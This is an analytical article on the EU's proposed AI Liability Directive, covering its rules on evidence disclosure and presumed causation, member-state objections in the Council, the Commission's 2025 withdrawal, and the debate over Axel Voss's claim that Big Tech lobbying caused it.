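# Axel Voss and the European Commission's withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive

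## What the AI Liability Directive would have done

The AI Liability Directive was a proposed European Union law on compensation for harm involving artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, introduced it in September 2022 to make such harm easier to prove in court. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Axel Voss, the German member of the European Parliament who led the Parliament's work on it, said the Commission had given in to lobbying by Big Tech.

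The AI Liability Directive was meant to complement two other EU laws by covering compensation claims that rest on somebody's fault. The AI Act, a 2024 regulation, sets safety and transparency duties for AI, which public authorities enforce through fines and orders. Among the systems it permits, the strictest duties apply to "high-risk" ones, such as certain tools for hiring or credit scoring. The Act does not compensate injured people, who must instead go to court to enforce civil liability, the legal duty to make good a harm. The revised Product Liability Directive covers some of these claims by making manufacturers liable for defective products, now expressly including software, without proof of fault. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026).

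### How the EU makes a law

In most fields, the Commission proposes a law and then needs the agreement of both the European Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the 27 member states negotiate and vote. The Council of the EU, in *The ordinary legislative procedure*, calls these two institutions co-legislators. A proposal can go through up to three readings. Neither institution faces a deadline at the first reading, according to the European Parliament's guide to the procedure, so a proposal can remain pending for years without anyone voting it down.

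In Parliament, one committee takes charge of each proposal and appoints a rapporteur, who drafts Parliament's position, speaks for Parliament on the proposal and leads negotiations with the Council together with the committee chair. The Legal Affairs Committee (JURI) was responsible for the directive, and its rapporteur was Voss, of the centre-right European People's Party. The Internal Market Committee (IMCO) gave an opinion, according to the European Parliament's official file history, *AI liability directive*. A rapporteur has a lot of say over the wording, but the committee, the full Parliament and the Council must all agree before a proposal becomes law.

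As a directive, the proposal would have set a result that each member state had to reach by changing its own law, whereas an EU regulation applies directly throughout the Union.

### Why harm from AI is hard to prove

Most compensation claims outside contract rest on fault-based liability, which requires the claimant to prove that the defendant broke a duty of care and that the breach caused the harm. Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove fault. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual justification that someone who runs a dangerous activity for their own purposes should also bear the loss when it causes harm. Product liability is a form of strict liability in which the claimant must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage.

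AI makes fault hard to prove because a machine's output comes between the human mistake and the injury. If a developer chose training data carelessly, the claimant would have to show that this carelessness led the system to produce the output that did the harm. But a system that learned statistical patterns from data has no line of code in which a programmer wrote the harmful instruction. It may also behave unpredictably in conditions unlike its training, and some systems keep learning in use, so the version an expert examines may no longer be the one that caused the accident.

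The number of firms involved also makes liability harder to establish, because any of them can blame another. Fernández Llorca and colleagues list data collectors, annotators, developers of training software, providers whose systems go into other systems, and manufacturers of the final product.

Researchers at the Commission's Joint Research Centre tested how bad the problem is using three cases, involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in education. They assumed the best situation for the claimant, in which the defendant hands over documentation, training data and logs. Even then, they found serious difficulties in proving causation, and concluded that the law should lighten the claimant's burden. This evidence is useful, but it comes from the Commission's own research centre, two months after the Commission made its proposal. The cases also cover only physical damage and leave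 out harm from pure software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is more cautious. It treats the adequacy of existing liability law as an open question for much the same reasons, since harms are hard to trace to design choices and responsibility is spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users.

The Commission also argued that the directive would help businesses. In the explanatory memorandum, reprinted in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), it warned that national courts would otherwise adapt existing rules case by case and that companies would face 27 different liability regimes. It cited a 2020 survey in which 43% of companies that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so named liability as an external obstacle, more than named any other. It estimated that the proposal would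 add roughly €500 million to €1.1 billion in market value in 2025. Cristina Frattone, in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), doubts that companies would have gained so much. The directive would have changed procedure but not the substance of national liability law, so a firm selling across borders would still have needed a lawyer in each country. She thinks it would have helped victims more than businesses, which seems right given how little national law it would have changed.

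### Article 3: access to the evidence

The 2022 proposal has nine articles, with the main provisions in Articles 3 and 4. Neither would have created a new right to compensation. National law would still have defined fault and determined which kinds of damage qualified for compensation, and member states could have kept rules more favourable to claimants.

The AI Act requires companies to document and log their high-risk systems but gives an injured person no right to see those records. Under Article 3 of the directive, someone who suspected that a high-risk system had harmed them would first have asked for the relevant evidence from the provider (the company that developed the system and put it on the market) or the deployer (whoever used it professionally). If the company refused, the person could have gone to court, even before suing anyone, with enough facts to make a claim plausible.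 The court could then have ordered the company to disclose or preserve the evidence, but it would have had to limit the order to what was necessary and proportionate and take trade secrets into account. Once a lawsuit was under way, the court could have ordered a company outside the suit to disclose evidence only after the claimant had made all proportionate attempts to get it from the defendant.

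If a defendant disobeyed the order, the court would have had to presume the breach of duty of care that the missing evidence was meant to prove. This presumption was rebuttable, meaning that the defendant could still disprove it. Refusing the claimant's initial private request would not have triggered the presumption.

Some critics of Article 3 were concerned about claimants and others about defendants. Frattone worried that having to show a "plausible" claim might overwhelm claimants who had not yet seen any evidence. In *AI Liability*, a brief for the German think tank cep, Kullas and Harta (2024) accepted that early disclosure might prevent futile lawsuits. But they objected that many member states' laws impose no such duty, and that only the defendant could be made to disclose evidence.

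### Article 4: the link between fault and output

Article 4 addressed the causal problem itself. A court would have presumed that the defendant's fault led to the AI system's output, or to its failure to produce one, if three conditions held:

1. The claimant had proved the defendant's fault, or the court had presumed it under Article 3. The fault had to be a breach of a duty directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred.
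2. In the circumstances, it was reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the output.
3. The claimant had proved that the output, or the lack of one, gave rise to the damage.

The proposal's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, give examples. Ignoring instructions for use that exist to prevent injury would count as the relevant kind of fault. Failing to file paperwork with an authority would not, at least in a claim for physical injury. If someone broke a duty to keep a system within a certain area and the damage happened outside it, the breach would be reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output.

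The presumption therefore covered only the causal link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output. The claimant still had to prove that the output caused the damage. Unless the defendant had defied a disclosure order, the claimant also had to prove the fault. The defendant could rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage.

For a provider of a high-risk system, only breaches of certain AI Act duties would have counted as fault. These duties covered the quality of training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity, and the prompt correction of systems that did not meet the rules. This would have given companies another reason to obey the AI Act, since a breach could have led to a lawsuit as well as a fine.

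For high-risk systems, the presumption of a causal link applied unless the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably get enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. For other systems, it applied only if the court found that proving the link would be excessively difficult for the claimant. A private person using AI at home was exempt unless they had materially interfered with how the system operated or had failed to set its operating conditions when they were required and able to do so.

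Kullas and Harta supported the presumption because AI systems are complex and opaque. But they objected that the exception for high-risk systems did not make clear what evidence was "sufficient" or when a claimant could "reasonably" get it. Frattone made a similar point about the phrase "excessively difficult". Courts in 27 countries would probably have interpreted these words differently, at least until the EU's Court of Justice settled their meaning, which would have conflicted with the directive's stated aim of legal certainty.

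Recital 15 left a larger gap. The directive would not have applied if an AI system only gave information or advice and a human then made the decision, because the claimant could trace the harm to the human. Frattone objects that people often follow a machine's recommendation without much scrutiny. She thinks the courts could have narrowed the gap, since the Court of Justice had already looked past the formal human decision in a case about credit scores from the German company Schufa. If they had not, much of the AI used in hiring or lending might have fallen outside the directive.

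### Strict liability: what Parliament wanted and the Commission postponed

Parliament had asked for much stronger rules. In October 2020 it adopted a resolution written by Voss, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), requesting a regulation that would make anyone operating a high-risk AI system strictly liable for the harm it caused. The resolution passed by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's official summary. That was a large majority, but the request did not bind the Commission, and voters elected a new Parliament in 2024.

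| | Parliament's resolution (2020) | Commission's proposal (2022) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Form | Regulation | Directive with minimum rules |
| High-risk systems | Operator strictly liable | Claimant proves fault; court normally presumes that it led to the output |
| Other systems | Court presumes the operator's fault; operator can disprove it | Claimant proves fault; court presumes its link to the output only where proof is excessively difficult |
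| Compensation | Caps of €2 million and €1 million for high-risk systems | National law decides |
| Insurance | Compulsory for high-risk systems | No duty; a later review considers it |

Compensation would have been capped at €2 million for death or harm to a person's health, and at €1 million for damage to property or for significant non-material harm that led to a verifiable economic loss. An operator of a high-risk system would have been liable even if it showed that it had taken care, unless the harm was caused by force majeure, an extraordinary event outside its control.

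Voss's own draft, which the European Parliament (2020) published that May, had higher caps of €10 million and €2 million. The figures are not quite comparable, because the draft's caps applied to all victims of one operation of the system together, while the adopted caps refer to a single affected person. The adopted text kept a clause reducing payments when several victims' claims together exceeded the maximum, so it is unclear how the cap would have worked in a large accident. The draft compared whoever deploys a high-risk system to the owner of a car or a pet, and modelled the insurance duty on motor insurance.

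Voss's 2020 draft also used "high-risk" more narrowly than the AI Act does. It listed drones, highly automated vehicles, autonomous traffic management systems, autonomous robots and autonomous cleaning machines in public places, but not hiring or credit tools. Parliament left the list blank in the final text. The draft was not hostile to industry either, since Voss argued in it that AI needed very few new liability rules, rejected publicly funded compensation schemes and wanted a five-year transition period for companies.

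The Commission considered strict liability with compulsory insurance but postponed the decision. In its public consultation, which drew 233 responses, citizens, consumer organisations and academics strongly supported it, while most businesses called it disproportionate. The Commission said it was waiting because national legal traditions differ and the AI products most likely to endanger the general public were not yet widely on sale. It also declined to reverse the burden of proof, saying this might hamper innovation. Article 5 instead required a review of strict liability and insurance within five years of the deadline for national laws, which fell two years after the directive took effect. The proposal the Commission later withdrew was therefore already the milder option, and any move to strict liability could have been seven years away.

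### The July 2024 update

Work on the directive stopped while the institutions finished the AI Act, whose definitions and duties it borrowed. In July 2024 Commission staff sent the member states a revised text to match the final Act. Most changes updated terms and cross-references, such as replacing "user" with "deployer". The only substantive change concerned deployers of high-risk systems. Under the 2022 text, a deployer was at fault if it disregarded the instructions for use, including those on monitoring, or fed the system irrelevant data. The update made failure to monitor a separate ground for fault and required input data to be sufficiently representative as well as relevant. Articles 3 and 5 stayed practically the same.

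Duties added to the AI Act during the negotiations were harder to deal with. In a companion note under the same title, the European Commission (2024) examined whether each one was directly intended to protect against the damage a claimant might suffer. If so, a breach could trigger the presumption in Article 4. These duties included assigning trained people to oversee high-risk systems. They also included requirements for developers of general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, to document their models and, for the most powerful, to test them and report serious incidents.

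The staff, who stressed that the note was not a Commission position, described the duties on general-purpose models as safeguarding "societal interests rather than addressing individual harm". On that reading, a developer's failure to run its safety tests would not have entitled an injured person to the presumption. The claimant would have had to look for a breach by a company further down the supply chain. In the note's example, a recruiting chatbot built on a general-purpose model, the AI Act's high-risk duties fall on the chatbot's provider.

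## What the official record shows about the withdrawal

The Commission's official reason for withdrawing the directive was "No foreseeable agreement". The best evidence on whether that was true is a set of written comments from 14 of the 27 member governments, which the Council of the EU circulated on 17 October 2024, four months before the withdrawal was announced. Hungary, which chaired the talks as holder of the Council's rotating presidency, had sent the governments four questions about Articles 3 and 4, the rules on access to evidence and on the presumed causal link. It did not ask whether they wanted the directive at all, so any government that rejected the whole idea did so unprompted.

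### What the governments wrote

Three governments opposed the directive or a core part of it, nine had doubts, and only Croatia was clearly supportive. Some of these classifications are debatable. Finland, for example, rejected only the disclosure rules, but those were half of the proposal's substance.

| Position | Government | Main reason or request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opposed | France | National law and product liability are enough; talks should not resume |
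| Opposed | Sweden | Remove the presumptions; courts should weigh evidence freely |
| Opposed | Finland | No disclosure before a lawsuit |
| Doubtful | Austria | Little relief for victims; unclear use alongside product liability |
| Doubtful | Belgium | Too complicated for victims |
| Doubtful | Czechia | No experience of such cases to judge the rules by |
| Doubtful | Denmark | Cover high-risk systems only |
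| Doubtful | Italy | Early disclosure fits badly with Italian law |
| Doubtful | Latvia | Fault too hard to prove; consider strict liability |
| Doubtful | Lithuania | Early disclosure goes too far; presumption needs fewer conditions |
| Doubtful | Netherlands | Conditions would make proof harder for Dutch claimants |
| Doubtful | Poland | Too little protection where a system is not high-risk |
| Supportive | Croatia | Presumption resembles existing Croatian law |
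| No position | Portugal | No comments on Article 4 "for the moment" |

France submitted the longest and most hostile comments, at 20 pages including an English translation. It wrote that French judges could already order the disclosure of evidence before a trial and presume that a fault had caused the damage. The revised Product Liability Directive would also spare some victims from proving fault. France thought the AI Liability Directive had so many exceptions that it might hinder fair compensation. It also found Article 4 confused, because a legal presumption normally binds the judge, but the "excessively difficult" test let the judge decide whether this one applied.

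France also wrote that, at a meeting on 17 May 2024, most member states had expressed major reservations about continuing the talks. This is an opponent's account of a closed meeting, but Sweden partly corroborates it, writing that it had previously raised objections "along with several other Member States".

Sweden supported the aim of helping injured people but doubted that the directive was necessary. Swedish courts already had similar disclosure powers, and Sweden objected to any statute that dictated what a judge must conclude from the evidence. Finland objected to letting people demand evidence before they had sued anyone. It expected victims to identify the right defendant themselves, with a lawyer's help, and to pay the winner's costs if they sued the wrong one. That rule is hard to apply to AI, largely because so many firms are involved.

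Czechia pointed out that its law already made businesses strictly liable in several situations, including for damage caused by vehicles, objects and business operations. It worried that a special fault-based regime for AI might overshadow these more generous rules. Italy could accept the presumption as long as it did not in effect become strict liability, but feared that early disclosure would encourage unfounded claims. Denmark thought that broad liability would push even the makers of low-risk systems to pay for high-risk safeguards.

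Other governments complained that the directive would do too little for victims. The Netherlands gave the example of an AI vacuum cleaner that bumps into a baby chair. The software may have failed to recognise the chair, or it may have recognised the chair but the steering failed. To use the presumption, the claimant would first have had to prove that the software was to blame, which an outsider cannot easily find out. The Dutch government wanted the presumption to cover the whole link between the defendant's fault and the damage.

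Belgium found a similar weakness in the duty to monitor a high-risk system. Monitoring mostly starts after the system has produced an output, so a company could easily show that its failure to monitor had not caused that output. Belgium would have preferred special rules for AI in the Product Liability Directive. Austria noticed that Articles 3 and 4 might conflict. A company that handed over its records under Article 3 could perhaps argue that the claimant now had enough evidence and no longer qualified for the presumption in Article 4.

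These objections seem to have damaged the directive more than the number of outright opponents did, because they conflicted with each other. Removing conditions to satisfy the Netherlands and Belgium would have strengthened the presumption, which Sweden, Denmark and Italy were unlikely to accept. Narrowing the presumption to satisfy Denmark would have left victims with even less help. Almost everyone agreed that the text was too complicated, but not on what a simpler version should do.

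Thirteen governments, including those of Germany and Spain, are missing from the paper, and Lithuania described its answers as preliminary. The reasons given are mostly detailed points of law and do not look like pretexts, but governments do not have to state all their motives. The comments therefore do little to show whether technology companies lobbied the ministries that wrote them.

### The last months of talks in the Council

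Hungary tried to rescue the proposal by redrafting Article 4. The redraft appeared in the Council of the EU's *Presidency discussion paper on the AI Liability Directive proposal* (2024) on 25 October, eight days after the comments. It cut the article from seven paragraphs to three, removing the distinction between high-risk and other systems, the list of AI Act breaches that counted as fault, and the two exceptions that the Netherlands wanted to delete. Claimants would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage. The redraft gave governments that wanted a simpler and stronger rule much of what they wanted, but offered less to those that doubted the need for any rule.

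Hungary's paper does not seem to have won over the directive's opponents. The day before the paper, Luca Bertuzzi (2024), in *France leads charge in effort to torpedo EU’s AI Liability Directive*, had written for the news service MLex that the directive was at serious risk of failing. Government experts discussed the directive on 11 November. According to Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU countries voice opposition to draft European AI Liability Directive*, France, Italy and Denmark were the most vocal in trying to kill it, and a large share of governments said they saw no added value in it. Some suggested waiting to see how the overlapping laws worked. Italy and Denmark had sounded milder in writing a month earlier, so the written comments may understate the opposition.

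The Council never voted on the directive, so nobody knows whether its opponents could have blocked it. Passing it would have required the votes of at least 15 governments representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France, Italy, Denmark, Sweden and Finland together have about a third of that population, so they could have blocked it if joined by one more country with a population the size of Czechia's.

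The European Parliament's file history records that Poland, which took over the Council presidency in January 2025, was interested in continuing work on the directive that year. This shows that the talks could have continued, but not that they would have succeeded, because a presidency sets the agenda but cannot produce a majority. The Commission's prediction that the talks would not succeed soon was still reasonable.

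### How the Commission withdrew the directive

The European Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it intended to withdraw the directive, in an annex to its *Commission work programme 2025* (2025). The annex lists 37 proposals that the Commission meant to withdraw within six months, and gives the lack of a foreseeable agreement as the reason for 22 of them. Sixteen of those 22 dated from 2018 or earlier. The proposed directive was less than two and a half years old, and for much of that time the institutions had put it aside to finish the AI Act.

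The Commission described several of the older proposals as "blocked", or noted that talks had stopped years before. It gave no such detail for the directive, adding only that it would assess whether to put forward another proposal or choose another type of approach. It used the same sentence for a proposed regulation on patents.

Three dates matter, according to the Council of the EU's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025):

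- **11 February 2025:** the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the directive.
- **16 July 2025:** the Commission approved the withdrawal.
- **6 October 2025:** the decision appeared in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

*Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025), the notice of 6 October in the Official Journal of the European Union, gave no new reasons and referred back to those given in February. It included only 32 of the 37 proposals on the February list. One of the five left out was a 2008 directive on equal treatment, which the Commission had also listed for lack of agreement. Being on the February list therefore did not mean that a proposal would be withdrawn, and the Commission could still have kept the AI Liability Directive.

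### How the Commission explained itself

Cynthia Kroet (2025), in *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission*, a report for Euronews, quotes the explanation Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič gave for all the withdrawals when he presented the programme. Some proposals had been stuck for many years, he said, and "We have serious doubt it would make progress this year." He called the list an invitation to debate and said the Commission might keep a proposal if Parliament and the Council committed to working on it extensively over the next year. On the same day, Bertuzzi (2025), in *We'll keep AI Liability Directive alive if legislators ask, EU Commission says*, judged that the Council was unlikely to ask for the directive to be kept. The offer therefore carried little risk for the Commission, although it gave Parliament five months to make a case.

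A week later, Ioana Mazilescu, an official in the Commission's justice department, told the Internal Market Committee that the main reason for the withdrawal was the difficulty of the file, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's article *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave a different reason. *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules* (Kroet, 2025) reports that she told the Legal Affairs Committee on 9 April that the directive would not have produced uniform rules across the EU. That is true of any directive, but the Commission had chosen that form after Parliament asked for a regulation. Her argument supports replacing the directive with a regulation better than it supports having no law. Agence Europe covered her appearance under the headline *Henna Virkkunen evasive in response to criticism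 from Committee on Legal Affairs*.

She had also spoken about competitiveness, telling the Financial Times in February that the EU wanted to cut bureaucracy and red tape, according to Kowatek's *Europe denies dropping AI liability rules under pressure from Trump*, a repost of a news article. This fits the work programme's subtitle, "A Bolder, Simpler, Faster Union". Unlike a lack of agreement, which means that the Commission could not get the law passed, a wish to cut red tape suggests that it no longer much wanted the law.

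By October 2026 the Commission had returned to its first explanation. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Joana Soares, Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports Commissioner Jozef Síkela's reply in a debate to members of Parliament who wanted the directive back. He said the Commission had supported the proposal but had met "a big reluctance by the Council to take this forward", and that nobody expected an agreement soon. He added that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already covered some aspects of liability. The Council papers from 2024 support his account of the governments' reluctance.

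None of these explanations accounts for the timing. The Commission was still pushing the proposal forward with an updated text in July 2024, and the Council's resistance was already plain that November. The Commission announced the withdrawal eight days after Voss had opened a consultation, which Inside Global Tech's *The Future of the AI Liability Directive* (2025) dates to 3 February 2025. In the same week, the US vice-president, JD Vance, gave a speech in Paris against EU regulation of AI. According to *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation* (Datta and Hartmann, 2025), the Commission added the directive to its list of withdrawals only in the final version of the work programme. That suggests a late decision, but the published documents contain no account of how the Commission reached it. The Commission normally withdraws proposals through its annual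 work programme, which could also explain the date.

### Parliament's own division

Parliament would also have had to agree, and support there was weaker than its large majority for strict liability in 2020 might suggest. Kosma Złotowski, the Polish conservative who drafted the Internal Market Committee's opinion, had rejected the whole text before the Commission's announcement, according to Agence Europe's *In European Parliament, right and left at loggerheads*. Social Democrats and the radical left backed the directive in an earlier debate covered by Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*. Voss also defended it in that debate because it would bring 27 national liability laws closer together. But he added that if Parliament could not create added value for businesses, consumers or member states, "we will consider dropping it".

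Kroet reports in *Lawmakers reject Commission decision to scrap planned AI liability rules* that on 18 February 2025 the Internal Market Committee chose to keep working on the directive despite the planned withdrawal. The committee's decision did not endorse the directive's content. Andreas Schwab, a German member of Voss's centre-right group, wanted to drop the proposal, concentrate on the AI Act and look at liability again in two years. Socialist and Green members criticised the Commission's decision.

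Three months later, on 20 May, the committee adopted an opinion rejecting the directive outright, by 32 votes to 15, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. The vote came too late to have caused the February announcement, but it made Šefčovič's offer much harder to take up. The Commission made its final decision two months after the vote. The opinion did not bind the Legal Affairs Committee, and neither that committee nor the full Parliament ever voted on the text, so Parliament had no formal position when the Commission withdrew the directive.

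### The legal limits on withdrawing a proposal

The EU treaties let the Commission change a proposal until the Council acts on it, but do not explicitly mention a right to withdraw one. In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in *Council v Commission*, case C-409/13, that the Commission can withdraw a proposal. The Commission had proposed a general framework for financial aid to countries outside the EU, under which it would have approved the individual aid packages. Parliament and the Council agreed to keep those decisions for themselves. The Commission then withdrew the proposal, and the Council challenged the withdrawal in court and lost.

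The Court held that the Commission's right to propose a law includes a right to withdraw the proposal before the Council has acted, but it set conditions. The Commission must give Parliament and the Council its reasons and, if either sues, support those reasons with convincing evidence or arguments. It must also take their concerns into account, because EU institutions have a duty to cooperate sincerely. It cannot use withdrawal to veto laws it dislikes. In the 2015 case, the Court allowed the withdrawal because the planned amendments would have defeated the purpose of the proposal.

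The AI Liability Directive differed because Parliament and the Council had not agreed on any amendments. A challenger could have argued that the Commission gave up too early, since the Polish presidency was willing to continue and Parliament had barely begun its work. The Commission could have cited the governments' comments, the November meeting and the Internal Market Committee's vote in response. It had also announced its intention to withdraw the proposal five months in advance and offered to reconsider. A lawsuit would probably have failed, though the 2015 judgment did not establish how long the Commission must wait before calling a proposal hopeless.

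Parliament did not ask the Court to annul the withdrawal. On 3 December 2025 its Legal Affairs Committee voted by 20 to 2, with one abstention, to recommend against doing so, according to the European Parliament's *Minutes* (2025). MLex's *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* reported solid opposition to a lawsuit on the centre-right. Some Socialists and Greens must also have backed the recommendation, since seven of them took part in other votes in the same session and only three members did not vote in favour. Their groups had defended the directive, so these members did not necessarily support the withdrawal, and some may have opposed a lawsuit because they expected to lose.

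Voss attended that day and took part in the session's roll-call votes. But the committee decided on the lawsuit behind closed doors and published no roll call for it, so his vote is not on record.

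## Voss's charge and the evidence of lobbying

Soon after the Commission announced the withdrawal, Voss accused it of giving in to lobbyists. He told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals that publishes news, that the reason for the "sudden U-turn" "likely lies in pressure from industry lobbyists". He said that Big Tech firms were terrified of having to answer for the harm their AI systems cause, and that the Commission "has caved". The word "likely" shows that Voss was inferring a motive, and in these remarks he did not name a company, a meeting or a document.

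Voss also wrote on LinkedIn that the withdrawal "benefits only Big Tech", according to *EU scraps proposed AI rules in wake of Paris summit* (Coulter, 2025), a report for the start-up news site Sifted. He added that a patchwork of 27 national legal systems would suffocate European start-ups and smaller firms. Both claims could be true even if lobbyists had no influence on the Commission, since companies often benefit from decisions they did nothing to bring about.

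### What Voss wanted

Voss had supported EU liability rules for AI since 2020, but he was not committed to the Commission's text. On 21 January 2025 his adviser, Kai Zenner, published a timetable for the directive. Stieffatre's *Timetable for AI liability directive coming into focus* gives the main dates: a six-week consultation from 3 February, a draft report on 4 June, another consultation in October and votes in early 2026. A week after Zenner published the timetable, Voss told the Internal Market Committee that he might drop the directive.

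In the consultation, Voss asked whether AI posed legal problems that existing rules did not cover, whether liability rules harmed innovation, and whether the directive should become a regulation. In one rather leading question, quoted in *EU lawmaker canvasses business to weigh scope AI liability rules* (Kroet, 2025), he wrote that companies would face 27 very different liability regimes because the Commission had chosen a directive. This, he wrote, would hurt start-ups in particular and widen their gap with large tech companies from outside the EU.

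Eight days after opening the consultation, Voss blamed the directive's withdrawal for the same 27 regimes. The two statements are most consistent if he wanted a regulation, as Parliament had requested in 2020. But they weaken his claim about start-ups, because by his own account start-ups would have faced 27 regimes under the directive too. Its withdrawal therefore cannot have made their position much worse.

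Zenner described the alternative two weeks after the announcement in *An AI Liability Regulation would complete the EU's AI strategy* (2025), a commentary for the Brussels think tank CEPS. He called the 2022 proposal overly cautious and wanted a regulation under which the riskier the system, the easier it would be for victims to prove their case. Systems that the AI Act prohibits would always trigger strict liability. Developers of large models would share liability with the firms that build on those models, and victims could claim for harms such as discrimination and large-scale disinformation. His proposal is closer to Parliament's 2020 resolution than to the text the Commission withdrew.

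In April 2025 Voss and Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who had been one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, asked the Commission to revive the directive. They proposed updating it as part of the digital simplification package planned for the end of the year, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI liability directive*. The package suited their case because they could present one set of liability rules as simpler than 27 national ones. Soares reports that by October 2026 Voss had made a more ambitious proposal for an international inspection regime modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with compulsory testing before AI systems go on sale, notification of incidents, and liability requirements.

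Voss had long supported liability rules, and as a centre-right politician he is an unlikely critic of business. But he had just lost the proposal he was in charge of, and blaming lobbyists was more comfortable than blaming a text he had considered dropping himself.

### Who asked for the withdrawal

On 31 October 2024, insurers publicly asked the Commission to withdraw the directive, more than three months before it announced that it would. Insurance Europe (2024), their federation, said it was unclear how the directive would interact with the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive. It expected vague standards of evidence to encourage lawsuits, which would discourage companies from developing AI and insurers from covering them. It also opposed compulsory insurance, which it thought could work only in mature markets where the risks are similar. In an updated paper, Insurance Europe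 added that a withdrawal would fit the Commission's commitment to reduce the regulatory burden.

Twelve industry associations also called for the directive's withdrawal on 29 January 2025, 13 days before the Commission announced it, in MedTech Europe's *Industry Coalition Calls for Withdrawal of AI Liability Directive* (2025). Some represent Big Tech companies, notably CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. Others represent makers of medical devices, medicines and home appliances, and two are general business groups from Czechia and Poland.

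The coalition mainly argued that the revised Product Liability Directive already covered software and AI, and that the EU should see how it worked before adding more rules. It also said companies were still adjusting to the AI Act and several other digital laws. It cited the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, and the Commission's promises to simplify regulation.

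One of its supporting claims was weak. The coalition wrote that Parliament's research service had confirmed the "absence of evidence of a clear legal gap". But by the coalition's own summary, the researchers had found only that the Commission's impact assessment was unclear about how the directive would interact with other laws, which does not show that no gap existed. In a later study, presented to the Legal Affairs Committee that January, the same service did point to a possible gap. According to Kroet, it warned of problems if large language models such as ChatGPT fell outside the Product Liability Directive.

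BusinessEurope, a federation of national employers' associations, had earlier taken a milder position. In *Product liability and AI liability directives*, it asked for stronger protection of trade secrets, limits on outside funding of lawsuits, and a delay until the AI Act was finished, but not for withdrawal. It complained that the easier rules on proof in both directives amounted to "guilty until proven innocent". This was an exaggeration for the AI Liability Directive, because claimants would normally still have had to prove fault. BusinessEurope's fear that claimants would use disclosure for "fishing expeditions" was more reasonable, and Italy later raised a similar objection in the Council.

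Industry and Voss's office disagreed most sharply about contracts. The coalition wanted companies to stay free to decide among themselves who pays when something goes wrong, and warned that the directive would disrupt these arrangements. Zenner thought this freedom mostly helps the stronger party. A large developer can make a small customer waive its right to recover money from the developer, leaving the customer to pay for faults in a model it did not build. This is probably the best argument that Big Tech gains from the absence of EU rules. But the directive, as proposed in 2022, had no rule on how companies should share liability, so Zenner's argument supports the regulation he wanted more than it supports the directive.

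### Who wanted liability rules

Consumer and civil-society groups were unhappy about the withdrawal but also had a low opinion of the proposal. The day after the announcement, CDT Europe, a digital rights organisation, called the withdrawal a "significant setback" for victims, according to Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive*. On 7 April it joined five other groups in a letter to Virkkunen and Michael McGrath, the justice commissioner. The others were the European consumer organisation BEUC, ARTICLE 19, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, Enforce and Mozilla, according to BEUC's *Open Letter to the European Commission* (2025).

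The six groups wrote that the directive "could be improved" and asked the Commission to start work on new rules that include liability without proof of fault. CDT's *Open Letter to the European Commission* (2025) gives the example of a customer who faces discrimination from an insurer's AI system and can hardly be expected to prove that this specific system caused the harm. The Product Liability Directive would not help the customer, because it does not cover discrimination and does not allow claims against a company that merely uses someone else's AI system, such as a bank or an insurer.

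The groups also adopted the Commission's language of simplification, arguing that one set of rules would be simpler than 27 national ones and that liability rules add no costs before a product goes on sale because they apply only after harm has occurred. Voss distinguished the directive from the AI Act in the same way. They were right that the directive would impose no formal duties before sale, but companies would still face costs because they would buy insurance, keep more records and perhaps avoid some risky uses in case somebody sued. Liability is partly intended to encourage such caution.

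No association specifically for start-ups signed either the industry statement or the civil-society letter, so neither is good evidence of what start-ups wanted. Specialists interviewed by IAPP disagreed about how the withdrawal would affect small firms. Peter Craddock, a lawyer at Keller and Heckman, said that differences between national liability regimes do not usually lead to massive differences in outcome. Ani Nozadze, of the company Compliance & Risks, expected member states to regulate separately if the EU did not, and thought this would be particularly expensive for small and medium-sized firms.

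The range of groups that wanted the withdrawal makes it hard to accept that it benefited "only" Big Tech. Big developers may not have benefited most. Commission staff had suggested that breaches of the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models would not trigger the withdrawn directive's presumption, and the revised Product Liability Directive still applies to software manufacturers. Companies that use AI systems made by others, many of them banks, employers and insurers, avoided more liability, because the withdrawn directive would have covered them and the Product Liability Directive generally does not.

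### What the lobbying records show

Technology companies spend about €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, over 50% more than four years earlier, according to Kroet's *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (2025). Meta spends the most, at €10 million. The figures come from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence. They also found that AI was the most lobbied topic in the first half of 2025 and that Big Tech held an average of three lobbying meetings a day, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025). Most of that half-year came after the Commission announced the withdrawal, and the spending figures cover lobbying on all digital laws, not just the directive.

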